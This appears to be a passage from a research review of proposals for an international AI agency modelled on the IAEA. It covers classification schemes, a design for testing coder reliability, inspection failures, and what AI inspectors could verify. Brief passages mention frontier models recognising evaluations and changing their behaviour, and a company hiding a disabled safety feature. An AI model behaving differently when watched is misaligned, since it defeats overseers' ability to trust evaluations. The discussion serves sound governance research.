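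Each body now has one place in the table, and the IAEA's dual mandate is its own category instead of a reason to give the agency two labels. The table also shows that the authority OpenAI proposed is a different kind of body from the IAEA, which it was named after. But the table leaves out safety standards, accident response and penalties. Each yes-or-no dimension doubles the number of cells, so a table covering all eight functions would need 256, far more than the number of proposals.

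Collier and colleagues also warn against typologies whose categories rest on different criteria. Their example is the political scientist Gabriel Almond's 1956 typology of political systems, which included Anglo-American, Continental European, preindustrial and totalitarian systems. Geography defines the first two types, economic development the third, and form of government the fourth. The Carnegie Endowment paper mixes criteria in a similar way under collective security, where its three models are an "IAEA-Type Organization" (an institution), an export control regime (a policy instrument), and crisis preparedness and response (a task). Klein and Patrick use these models as discussion headings, which can be looser than categories, but anyone who used them as categories would have trouble placing an IAEA-type organisation that also responded to crises.

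According to Nickerson and colleagues, who draw on the sociologists Kenneth Bailey and Max Weber, an ideal type is an extreme case that a researcher constructs to see how far real cases depart from it. Bailey compares it to the highest value in a data set. A "constructed type", which starts from real cases, is more like the average. A real institution can be fairly close to two ideal types without matching either, so the rule against placing a case in two categories does not apply.

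Ho and colleagues have a strong defence for placing the IAEA under two of their four institutions. They call the institutions "idealized models" and say that the functions could be divided in many ways, and that existing or new bodies might fill the roles. Their summary introduces the IAEA and its fuel bank with "Cf.", which marks a comparison rather than assigning the agency to a category. Read this way, the double placement is useful because a Governance Organization could learn from one part of the IAEA and a body that distributes AI could learn from another. Forcing the agency into a single category would lose one of these lessons and make the paper less accurate.

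The defence also applies to differences between frameworks. Nickerson and colleagues argue that researchers should look for useful taxonomies because nobody can define the correct one, and that a taxonomy's purpose should determine which characteristics it uses. In their example, a buyer who cares about processing power needs to classify computers by processor and memory, while one who cares about how people use them needs to classify them by interface and the number of programs they can run at once. The two schemes could group the same computers differently and both be right. Ho and colleagues started from problems and Maas and Villalobos from existing proposals, so we should expect their labels to differ somewhat.

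The defence has limits. "Idealized" may just mean simplified, since Ho and colleagues do not mention Weber or measure how far any precedent departs from a model. An ideal type also exaggerates the features it picks out, whereas their Governance Organization only "possibly" monitors compliance. The defence fits Maas and Villalobos less well, because they call their scheme a taxonomy of seven "distinct" models. However, they also list examples under several models and ask whether AI needs hybrids like the IAEA.

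Readers can also undo the defence. *Ideal Types and the Problem of Reification* observes that social scientists know ideal types are constructs, yet still tend to treat them as things that exist. Similarly, a later author who takes only the enforcement label from the review turns a comparison into a description of the agency.

### How far the categories overlap

If double placement is legitimate, it is more useful to ask how much the categories have in common. The example below compares four categories that include the IAEA, using letters for five functions: S for setting standards, I for supporting implementation, M for monitoring compliance, C for controlling inputs and D for distributing access. The coding is this reference's own and appears in none of the three papers.

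| Category | Code | Basis in the text | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Organization, Ho and colleagues | {S, I, M, C} | Its cell in the paper's grid runs under all four rulemaking functions | The main discussion includes S and I, adds M with a "perhaps", and never gives it C |
| Coordination, Maas and Villalobos | {S, I, M} | Detailed regulation, help with national implementation, certification, monitoring | All of these are things such bodies "may" do, and monitoring occurs only "in some cases" |
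| Enforcement, Maas and Villalobos | {M, C} | Verification and licensing; export-control lists and tracking of key materials | Bans might count as S |
| Conditional access, Carnegie Endowment | {D, M} | Technology shared on condition of safeguards | Training and required safety standards might add I and S |

The C in the first row has the weakest support of any code in the table. When describing the organisation, Ho and colleagues come closest to input control by suggesting that states might get computing resources only if they take part, but they present this as an incentive to join, not as one of the organisation's tasks. The grid's example of existing input control is semiconductor export restrictions, which governments run themselves.

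The overlap between two categories is their Jaccard index, the number of functions they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The Governance Organization and the coordination model share S, I and M out of a total of S, I, M and C, so their overlap is 3/4. The right-hand column repeats the calculation without functions that a source singles out as optional or does not clearly assign. The Governance Organization then loses M and C, and the coordination model loses M, leaving both as {S, I}.

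| Pair of categories | Overlap with full codes | Overlap with reduced codes |
|---|---|---|
| Governance Organization and coordination | 3/4 | 1 |
| Governance Organization and enforcement | 2/4 | 0 |
| Governance Organization and conditional access | 1/5 | 0 |
| Coordination and enforcement | 1/4 | 0 |
| Coordination and conditional access | 1/4 | 0 |
| Enforcement and conditional access | 1/3 | 1/3 |

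With optional functions included, monitoring is the only function in all four categories and the only one that coordination and enforcement share. Without them, the categories split into two groups that share no functions. In one group, the Governance Organization and the coordination model become identical, since both write standards and help countries follow them. In the other, enforcement and conditional access both still involve checking.

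The results depend on debatable coding decisions. Every task in the coordination model follows the word "may", so a coder who dropped every optional task would have none left to compare. The reduced codes drop only monitoring, because Maas and Villalobos limit it further to "some cases". But they list certification separately, without that limit, and Ho and colleagues define monitoring to include issuing certificates. If certification counts as monitoring, the coordination model keeps M, its overlap with enforcement rises back to 1/4, and its overlap with the reduced Governance Organization falls from 1 to 2/3. The overlap between the Governance Organization and enforcement stays at 0.

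That zero depends on how a coder treats bans. The enforcement model includes bans and moratoria, and a ban is arguably a very strict standard. Adding S for this reason would raise the reduced overlap with the Governance Organization from 0 to 1/4. The overlap for Carnegie's category depends even more on the coder's choices. Under Klein and Patrick's scheme, a country receiving AI technology would have to conform to safety standards, and one of their nuclear precedents helps states carry out safeguards. Adding S and I on these grounds would raise the overlap with the full Governance Organization from 1/5 to 3/5.

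Each set has so few functions that changing one letter can change a fraction a great deal, so the fractions are more useful for finding a disagreement than for measuring its size. They also weight all functions equally and do not distinguish between types of monitoring. A country that reports on itself and a country that admits inspectors to its data centres both get an M, although governments would regard these as very different commitments.

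### Which disagreements are only verbal

One way to test a disagreement over a label is to replace the label with a list of functions. If the two sides then agree, they disagreed only about words.

By this test, much of the variety in the IAEA's labels is only in the wording. The review cites the agency's safeguards under enforcement, the United Nations experts cite them under monitoring and severe risks, and Klein and Patrick discuss them under collective security, but all three are referring to inspections. The fuel bank is a precedent for a "Frontier AI Collaborative" in one paper and for "distribution of benefits" in another, but both papers treat it as a way to supply a technology under controlled conditions. "Governance organization" and "coordination" are also nearly two names for one category, since their overlap is at least 2/3 in every version of the coding above.

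Other disagreements would remain even if the labels were dropped. The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 would inspect and audit, whereas the Governance Organization might never monitor anyone. Defining "enforcement" cannot settle whether a new agency should have inspectors. If it had them, governments would still have to decide whether the inspectors should check national regulators or inspect data centres directly. Maas and Villalobos report that Trager and colleagues prefer certifying countries partly because domestic regulators would then do the close inspection, which reduces the risk of industrial secrets spreading.

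Proposals also disagree in substance about where benefit-sharing belongs. Ho and colleagues assign access and rulemaking to separate institutions, while Belfield assigns both to one agency. The two designs would differ in who could refuse a country technology after a bad inspection. Control of inputs raises a similar question, because either the agency or the governments that export chips could decide who gets them.

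Some disagreements are about what a text means, as with the two labels that the review gives The Elders' short statement. Listing a proposal's functions cannot settle these disagreements, because readers may disagree about which functions to list. Only the authors or a longer version of the proposal could settle them.

### A test with independent coders

The overlap calculation is weak because all the sets came from a single coding. A proper test would have several people code the same texts separately and measure how often they agreed. Neither Ho and colleagues nor Maas and Villalobos report such a test. Informal methods are common in other fields too. Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers proposing taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business, and found that over 40 per cent did not identify their method.

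The 49 proposals in the review, plus the calls from 2026, would be a good starting sample. Coders should read the original texts, since later summaries sometimes strengthen a proposal's powers. There should be at least three coders, none of whom wrote a proposal or a typology. They would practise on texts outside the sample, then code the sample independently, using written definitions fixed in advance. The definitions would need to cover the difficult cases above: whether certification counts as monitoring, whether a ban counts as a standard, and how to code the word "may".

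The coders would work in two stages. First, they would mark each function in each text as stated, implied or absent, and separately record enforcement, defined as a penalty. They would then see the typologies for the first time and label each proposal twice, once with the single best category and once with every category that fits. They would also label each proposal under two definitions of enforcement, one that includes monitoring and one that excludes it. Because the texts and coders would stay the same, comparing the labels would show how much each sorting rule changes them.

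The IAEA's name may influence coders, so the test should hide it from some of them. For each text, a randomly chosen half of the coders would read a version that replaces the name with "an existing international agency". If coders who saw the name found more monitoring than those who did not, they would be adding functions from the IAEA that the proposal did not include.

Simple percentages of agreement can mislead, because people who code carelessly will still agree quite often by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two coders, corrects for this:

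κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read 40 proposals and decide whether each asks for monitoring. They both answer yes for 28 and no for 4, and they disagree about the other 8, with each coder answering yes to 4 of them. They therefore agree on 80 per cent of the texts. Each coder answered yes 80 per cent of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each had answered yes only half the time, the same 80 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. The correction matters here because monitoring is so common in proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

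With three or more coders, Krippendorff's alpha would be more suitable. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle missing answers. It can also count partial agreement when coders choose several labels. If one coder chose coordination and enforcement and another chose only enforcement, they would share one of two labels, so the pair would count as half a disagreement. By a common convention, researchers rely on values of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. With about 50 texts, the estimates would be imprecise, so the results should include margins of error.

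The pattern of agreement among coders would help identify why the labels conflict. If coders agreed about the functions but the labels changed from one typology to another, the sorting rules would be the cause. If they agreed about the functions but disagreed on labels even within one typology, its categories would need clearer definitions. If they disagreed about the functions, the proposals would be too vague to classify reliably. In that case, coders should agree much less about Altman's brief remark in New Delhi than about Belfield's five-phase plan.

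## Monitoring, enforcement, safety standards and promotion under one name

The IAEA combines functions that need different staff, powers and incentives, so a proposal that borrows its name without separating them leaves some hard design decisions unmade. Someone who treats monitoring and enforcement as one task can avoid specifying who will respond to a breach. Treating safeguards and safety standards as one makes it unclear whether the agency is meant to detect cheating or prevent accidents. A proposal that promises both promotion and safeguards still needs to specify which benefits the agency can provide without adding to the danger.

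### Did detection fail, or the response?

An inspection regime can fail to stop a violation because inspectors miss it or because other people don't act on what the inspectors find. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) reviews how international inspectorates dealt with three countries. The Iran case concerns the IAEA, while the Syria and Russia cases concern the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which Wasil treats as a similar body.

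In Wasil's account, Iran began a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and IAEA inspectors found violations only after Iranian whistleblowers had revealed it. Once the inspectors knew where to look, the agency reported Iran to the Security Council, sanctions followed, and the sanctions led to a deal that took effect in 2016. Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. In 2018 the United States withdrew and reimposed its own sanctions. The Trump administration complained, among other things, that the inspection provisions were too weak, which the deal's defenders denied. But the deal began to collapse because the United States withdrew, which could happen without inspectors missing any violations.

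The OPCW's inspectors did their job in Syria, and in 2021 the organization found the country in violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention and suspended some of its privileges. Stronger measures needed Security Council approval and stalled there because Russia, which has a veto, supported Syria.

The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and it imposed sanctions. Wasil reports that the OPCW opened no official investigation, although it can launch some inspections at 12 hours' notice, so no neutral body tested the rival government's accusation. Wasil also writes that Russia "lost its seat on the OPCW", which probably means its place on the organisation's governing council rather than its membership.

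AI policy researcher Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* in June 2025, while Israel and the United States were bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Brundage likes the idea of an IAEA for AI and thinks it needs access to the largest data centres and their supply chains, as well as credibility, meaning that nearly everyone trusts the agency to establish the facts without taking sides. Brundage argues that the real IAEA largely has both and that no one really doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but that this did not prevent the bombing.

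The United States and Israel apparently still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder for inspectors to establish than enrichment is to measure. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and expects a similar one for AI. An agency could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, since each costs billions of dollars, but not of the largest thousand. It might also struggle to find out whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research.

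Brundage also borrows the idea of breakout time, the interval between deciding to build a weapon and having one. The deal with Iran aimed at about a year. Monitoring helps enforcement only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

If inspectors check every month and breakout takes a year, governments have about eleven months to negotiate or apply pressure. Brundage thinks it conceivable, though far from certain, that some dangerous changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds. Even excellent inspectors would report such changes too late for a board of governments to respond, so an agency worried about them would have to block them beforehand, perhaps with controls built into chips or a licence that developers need before training.

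Events in Iran since June 2025 have added a problem that neither Wasil nor Brundage discusses. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since then, and the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November. By the agency's figures, Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent typical of weapons. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but the agency had been unable to make one for about seventeen months. It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had first told it about in June 2025, and which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started.

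*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the latest quarter. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that no technical reason kept the inspectors out, and accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. Iran has said it will resume its obligations when conditions allow, but that talks cannot proceed under American threats against its nuclear facilities. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, calling access "Iran's legal obligation".

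The attacks explain why the inspections stopped, but they don't by themselves justify a refusal that has lasted a year and a half. The agency now knows less about Iran's uranium than it did before anyone used force to deal with it.

| Case | What happened to detection | What happened to the response |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, until 2016 | Late, and prompted by whistleblowers; then effective | Sanctions, followed by a deal |
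| Iran, 2018 | Inspections were part of the deal | The United States left the deal |
| Iran, since June 2025 | No access to the bombed sites; uranium stock unverified | Military strikes, before the loss of access |
| Syria, 2021 | The OPCW found a violation | Suspended privileges; nothing stronger from the Security Council |
| Russia, 2024 | An American finding, with no OPCW investigation | American sanctions |

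More inspectors with wider access might have exposed Iran's programme sooner, but they would not have changed the vote on Syria. To prevent that kind of failure, an AI agreement would need penalties that no single power can block, such as the automatic export ban Belfield attaches to the International AI Agency, and exporters willing to apply it to a friendly country. It would also need a rule about what happens to inspectors' access if one member attacks another's data centres. A call for an agency "with teeth" does not by itself address these requirements.

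### Cheats and accidents

As its subtitle indicates, Seokki Cha's *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (2024) draws lessons from the IAEA's nuclear safety regulations, not from the agency's inspections for diverted material. The difference is easy to miss because "safeguards" and "safety" sound alike, and people in AI policy use both words for the tests and protections that developers apply to their models.

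A nuclear plant can pass a safeguards inspection and fail a safety review, or the reverse. The day before the 2011 tsunami, a safeguards inspector could have found all the uranium at Fukushima where the records placed it. The reactors melted down because they could not withstand the flood, which is a matter for safety reviewers. Conversely, a well-run reactor with no accidents could supply plutonium for a bomb.

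An AI developer could likewise satisfy one kind of agency while failing the other's test. If a company declared all its chips and trained a model within the agreed limit on compute, an agency built on safeguards would find nothing wrong, even if the company never tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons. An agency built on safety standards would probably praise a laboratory with a good testing programme that secretly lent a tenth of its chips to a military project.

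| | AI agency built on safety standards | AI agency built on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it visits | National regulators, and developers that invite a review | Data centres, chip makers and other sites covered by an agreement |
| What it checks | Model testing, security, incident procedures and the quality of national rules | Whether chips, training runs and model weights match what their owners declared |
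| Whether its findings bind | No; they are advice unless national law or a contract adopts them | Partly; the state has promised to admit inspectors and correct breaches, but others impose most penalties |
| What it assumes about the operator | The operator also wants to avoid an accident | The operator may be hiding something |

The difference in the last row affects daily work. A safety reviewer can learn a lot by asking engineers what worries them, but a safeguards inspector cannot rely on their answers. An AI agency that hired mostly safety reviewers would have trouble becoming an inspectorate later, and developers who had spoken freely to it when it was only advising them might stop.

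Many accounts of the analogy mix safeguards with safety standards. Brundage would have inspectors check that chips are not going missing and that nobody is carrying out model weights on thumb drives, which is close to safeguards. The same agency would audit AI systems against safety and security standards. Wasil also describes the IAEA as setting standards and inspecting countries for compliance with the NPT, although its standards are mostly about safety and the NPT inspections are about diversion of nuclear material.

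The IAEA handles both safety and safeguards, so one AI agency could reasonably do both. But the IAEA's safety standards are mostly optional, and it has no general right to conduct safety audits. Brundage wants an audit of everyone with very large amounts of computing power, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal also seemed to involve compulsory safety audits of AI developers. Such audits may be a good idea, but the IAEA is not a precedent for them, because they would combine the subject matter of its safety work with the legal force of its safeguards.

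A standards agency could be useful without inspectors. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, suggested that an international AI agency could help align diverging American and European rules. This would require experts to draft rules and governments willing to adopt them. Such an agency would probably be much easier to negotiate because nobody would have to open a data centre to foreign officials, but it would provide little reassurance about a rival determined to cheat.

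AI blurs the line between safety review and inspection in one respect. The disabled safety feature in Brundage's example is a safety lapse, but it is also deliberate and hidden, so a reviewer who depended on the company's goodwill would probably not discover it. An agency concerned with accidents might therefore need some of an inspector's methods and the legal powers to use them.

### What AI inspectors could measure

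Much of the argument over the analogy concerns the IAEA as a whole. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, instead examines 24 tools that the agency's Department of Safeguards uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. For each tool, Krawec looks for a counterpart in AI model development and compute, then asks how hard the counterpart would be to build, whether it needs cooperation between countries, who would want it and how soon it could start.

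The agency uses three kinds of information: what a state reports, what the agency collects through its own inspections and other activities, and everything else, including news, satellite pictures of a site and tips from other governments. Analysts compare the three. A country can falsify its own report fairly easily, but making that report agree with an inspector's measurements and a supplier's shipping records is harder.

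Many of the IAEA's tools rely on measuring nuclear material and have no direct equivalent for software. Krawec examines three that do not depend on detecting radioactivity and rates how feasible each would be for AI.

The Open Source Information System gets the highest rating. This database uses keywords about nuclear technology to automatically gather news, government publications, scientific articles and social media posts. It updates twice a day and tags each item by country, facility and topic, and software estimates each item's relevance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the items for the countries they follow. An AI version could collect model announcements, patents, research papers and records of chip shipments. Independent researchers could build one without permission from any company or state.

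Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can report to the IAEA more often than their agreements require and on more subjects, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI developers already publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests that they add incident reports, the results of red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) and news of outside audits. This depends on companies' willingness, although governments can encourage them by threatening to legislate. California's SB 53 already requires developers of frontier models to report incidents.

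The physical inventory listing gets the lowest rating. It lists each item of nuclear material at a facility, with its type, quantity, form and location. For AI, the operator of a data centre would submit a confidential list of its chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers this conceptually sound, but it would require a central body with the power to demand the lists, and no such body exists.

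The tools that could be used soonest do not need an IAEA for AI. They are also the weakest against cheating, because secret projects rarely publish information about themselves and a dishonest company can leave things out of a voluntary report. Krawec recommends combining open sources, voluntary disclosures and third-party checks, much as the IAEA combines its three streams of information. A database of public information would then be a first layer, useful mainly for spotting inconsistencies.

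Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes the more basic objection that AI capabilities offer nothing like the physical evidence nuclear inspectors can check. The paper rates six arrangements for governing AI, including the IAEA as a possible model, on criteria taken from political theory. The IAEA scores "strong" for accountability, largely because its inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotope ratios and detect tiny traces of nuclear material. For AI, a test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a model that fails the test might succeed with a better prompt or more training.

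The difficulty grows as models improve. Evaluators may need to understand tasks that an AI system performs better than any available expert, a problem that nuclear inspectors don't face when they measure a reactor's fuel. Unlike nuclear material, some frontier models can also recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. Rost cites a study in which models recognised evaluations with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and concludes that without an answer to this, an IAEA for AI would have the form of the original institution "without its epistemic foundation".

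This is a serious objection to an agency that certifies models as safe, but a much weaker one to an agency that counts chips. Hardware is physical, comes in discrete units and takes up a lot of room. Brundage argues that its supply chain is easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because TSMC makes most of the advanced chips and ASML makes the machines that TSMC depends on. Krawec's hardware inventory gets a low rating because it lacks an authority, not because servers would be hard to count.

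Rost's contrast also makes nuclear monitoring look a little simpler than it is. IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material as a proxy for a country's ability or intention to build a bomb, because nobody can build one without it. They cannot prove that a country has no hidden facilities, as they learned in Iraq and are learning again at Isfahan. Compute is also a proxy, but a less stable one, because the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls as methods improve, while a bomb will always need a certain minimum of uranium or plutonium. A compute threshold that catches every dangerous model this year may therefore miss some next year. An agency that monitored compute would have to keep revising its threshold, and it would need model evaluations, despite their flaws, to decide where to set it.

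### Benefits as a risk and as an inducement

Mandatory inventories and inspections require states to give up some control, and the IAEA has offered them something in return. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) examines what AI policy can learn from the agency's dual mandate to promote peaceful nuclear technology and prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. It cites two studies relevant to the possibility that the promotion helped countries towards such weapons.

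Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, assembled a dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced threats to their security. The pattern held even for assistance that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann supported the statistics with short case studies of India and Pakistan, and concluded that every form of nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

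These were deals between governments, so they do not show what the IAEA's own aid did. Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the effects of that aid in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, using data on the agency's technical cooperation projects since 1972. They expected some kinds of aid to make a weapons programme cheaper and therefore more likely. The aid that mattered was for the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel. Receiving it was a statistically significant factor in decisions to seek nuclear weapons, and the effect was large enough to be important in practice.

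Brown and Kaplow's result is narrower than Fuhrmann's and more useful to someone designing an agency. It suggests that an agency should be most careful with help that brings a country closer to making weapons material, and it gives no reason to worry about help such as radiotherapy equipment.

Both studies are observational, and a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training, so some of the association may exist because the ambition led to the assistance. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) soon debated Fuhrmann's article with Fuhrmann in the same journal, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Hymans (2011) argued that civil cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons, which is nearly the opposite of Fuhrmann's claim.

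Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared countries that had nuclear energy programmes, meaning power reactors in operation or under construction, with countries that did not. Countries with programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did pursue them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

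Miller accepts that reactors bring skills and materials that a weapons programme can use, but argues that they also attract attention. A country building reactors buys equipment from foreign firms, which intelligence agencies can watch or infiltrate, and its sites are visible and usually come under safeguards. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on foreign fuel and parts. On this view, these political effects roughly cancel the technical help that reactors give a weapons programme.

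The findings conflict less than their titles make it seem, because the studies measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, Brown and Kaplow counted aid projects, and Miller looked at whether a country had a power programme. A country can receive fuel-cycle training without building a power station. Miller cites Brown and Kaplow twice, first among studies that link assistance to weapons and then among those that show a surprisingly weak link between energy programmes themselves and weapons.

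Miller's explanation also does not support sharing technology freely. The restraints exist largely because governments feared from the start that nuclear energy would spread nuclear weapons, and worked to prevent it. Miller calls that fear a partly "self-defeating prophecy". An AI agency that distributed powerful systems without similar scrutiny could not expect the same result.

Defenders of the dual mandate also reply that many states accept inspection because of the benefits. Brown and Kaplow themselves call the agency's aid an important piece of the non-proliferation regime's central bargain, and Rost observes that the exchange of civilian technology for safeguards has lasted more than five decades. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, defends the IAEA as a precedent for AI because the agency developed ways to govern a technology that demands "promotion and restraint" at once.

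If that is right, comparing states that received aid with states that did not misses part of the benefit. In an invented example with 100 states, 60 accept inspection without aid. Of those, 2 per cent seek weapons, as do 10 per cent of the other 40, which makes 5.2 weapons programmes on average (1.2 + 4). If aid persuades 95 states to accept inspection but doubles the risk among them to 4 per cent, the average falls to 4.3 (3.8 + 0.5). Aid then reduces the total number of programmes even though each inspected state is more likely to seek weapons. If the risk among inspected states rose to 5 per cent, the average would be 5.25, slightly higher than without aid.

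The real numbers are unknown, especially how many states would have refused inspection if they had received nothing in return. Some would surely have accepted it anyway, to reassure their neighbours or to be reassured about them. The reply is therefore plausible, but it does not establish that the bargain's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

For AI, the bargain depends on what the agency provides. Access to a model that runs on someone else's servers is like a fuel supply in that the supplier can cut it off after a breach, but nobody can recall a copy of the model's weights. Chips fall in between, because the recipient keeps them but they become outdated. Brown and Kaplow's finding suggests a similar ranking by risk, with medical or educational applications at one end and help with training frontier models at the other. But the countries with the most to hide may want only the risky kind.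 If so, the safe benefits will mainly attract states that the agency had little need to inspect. Krawec leaves the agency's technical cooperation programme as a subject for further research.

The designers of an AI agency would have to decide whether it should both inspect states and supply them with technology. A single agency could withhold benefits from a state that fails an inspection, but it may neglect one job for the other. Roberts reports in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that conflicting goals within the IAEA have sometimes slowed the adoption of better detection tools, because it is unclear whether assistance, safeguards or safety should come first. Two agencies would each have a clearer purpose, but the one supplying technology would have to be willing to stop when the other reported a breach.

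## How the IAEA name is used in public argument

Most people who call for an "IAEA for AI" do not ask whether one agency should both inspect states and supply them. They mention the IAEA in a speech, an interview or a hearing, where a familiar name can be useful in ways that a list of powers would not be.

### What a speaker gains from the name

In May 2023, a few days before OpenAI published its proposal, Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Gary Marcus. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator Dick Durbin said that even a great American agency would have no power over AI from abroad, and asked how anyone could give an international body the authority to regulate everybody fairly. Marcus, who had recently proposed such a body in *The Economist*, said he was probably not the person to answer. Altman admitted that a call for something global sounded naive, then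 said, "There is precedent. We've done it before with the IAEA."

Altman cited the IAEA to show that an international agency for AI is possible, without showing how to create one. It is a fair example. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that states founded the IAEA during a tense phase of the Cold War, so rivalry between the United States and China does not by itself rule out an agency for AI. But the example doesn't answer Durbin's question about authority. Durbin had already set the nuclear comparison aside because the American government was involved in nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies were developing AI. Altman replied by pointing to the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive processors and American power over the companies, none of which depends on the IAEA's existence.

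Speakers also use the name to convey how high the stakes are. OODA Loop quotes Altman in India that June, describing the IAEA as the world's way of saying "OK, very dangerous technology, let's all put (in) some guard rails". Hundreds of scientists had recently signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman's remark simplifies the agency's history, since most of the tasks in its Statute are meant to promote nuclear energy, but it conveys alarm in a way that is easy to understand.

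Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, report that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who helped create the atomic bomb and later regretted its consequences. Hassabis didn't explicitly endorse the comparison. He answered by calling for an international institution to govern AI, with the IAEA as a guide. In doing so, he treated the danger as real and suggested that somebody could manage it.

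A third advantage of the name is that people who want different things can support it. iGlobenews' *IAEA Safeguards* calls for an agency to carry out "objective and independent verification of national AI systems". Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, focus more on the IAEA's technical help to states and the independence of its staff. They note that in 2003 the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States by telling the Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Guterres mainly wanted help for governments. Each of these supporters can point to a real part of the agency because the IAEA both promotes and controls nuclear technology, the combination that Law and Ho studied.

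### Usage and motive

Speakers use the name in these ways, but the record does not show that any of them chose it to alarm the public or to attract allies with different aims.

Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Making Science Public (2024), a blog that discusses metaphors for AI, quotes the charge that regulation inspired by nuclear weapons won't stop people building powerful AI, but "will protect tech companies from competition". Whether or not it is correct, this prediction doesn't establish what OpenAI's leaders wanted when they proposed an authority in 2023. It is plausible, because a large company can afford auditors and secure data centres more easily than a small one can. But OpenAI's proposed authority would have covered only projects above a threshold, which small companies would not reach, so the effect on competition would depend on where the threshold was and how fast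 it rose.

Altman openly stated one political aim when he told the senators that the United States should lead, and that it could set international standards that other countries would need to "collaborate with and be part of".

Röhrlich finds a similar mixture of aims behind the IAEA itself. President Eisenhower presented his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal as a way to share civilian nuclear technology and prevent the spread of weapons. The proposal was also meant to make nuclear development look legitimate despite its risks, turn public attention from military to peaceful uses, and shape the postwar order. In Röhrlich's view, building regulation for a technology is always partly a claim to leadership in it. If so, a self-interested motive behind a call for an AI agency would be a weak argument against the agency. The IAEA had self-interested founders too, and most of the critics discussed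 below still think it does its job at least reasonably well.

### The comparison that comes with the name

A speaker who names the IAEA is talking about an institution, but listeners may also hear a claim that AI resembles nuclear technology. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023) lists 55 analogies for AI and the policy concerns that go with them. For example, people who see AI as a product tend to think of product-safety law, while those who compare it to nuclear weapons think of geopolitics, races between states and proliferation. Maas argues that proposals modelled on the IAEA, CERN or the World Trade Organization often make such comparisons implicitly. These comparisons affect which AI problems people consider global and whether they think a new organisation is necessary and feasible.

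How much the IAEA's name affects opinion is uncertain. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime described as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured law-and-order policies, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. If the IAEA's name works the same way, it influences some opinions without determining them. A researcher could test this by describing the same powers to two groups and mentioning the IAEA to only one.

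Maas does not want people to stop using analogies, and thinks an analogy can't really be wrong, only more tenuous or less suitable for a given purpose. The danger is adopting one without noticing, since other analogies are always available and each supports a different story about regulation.

### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

The most common complaint about the analogy is that AI and nuclear technology are too different. Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, replies in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that scholars often use the comparison in ways that do not require the two to be alike.

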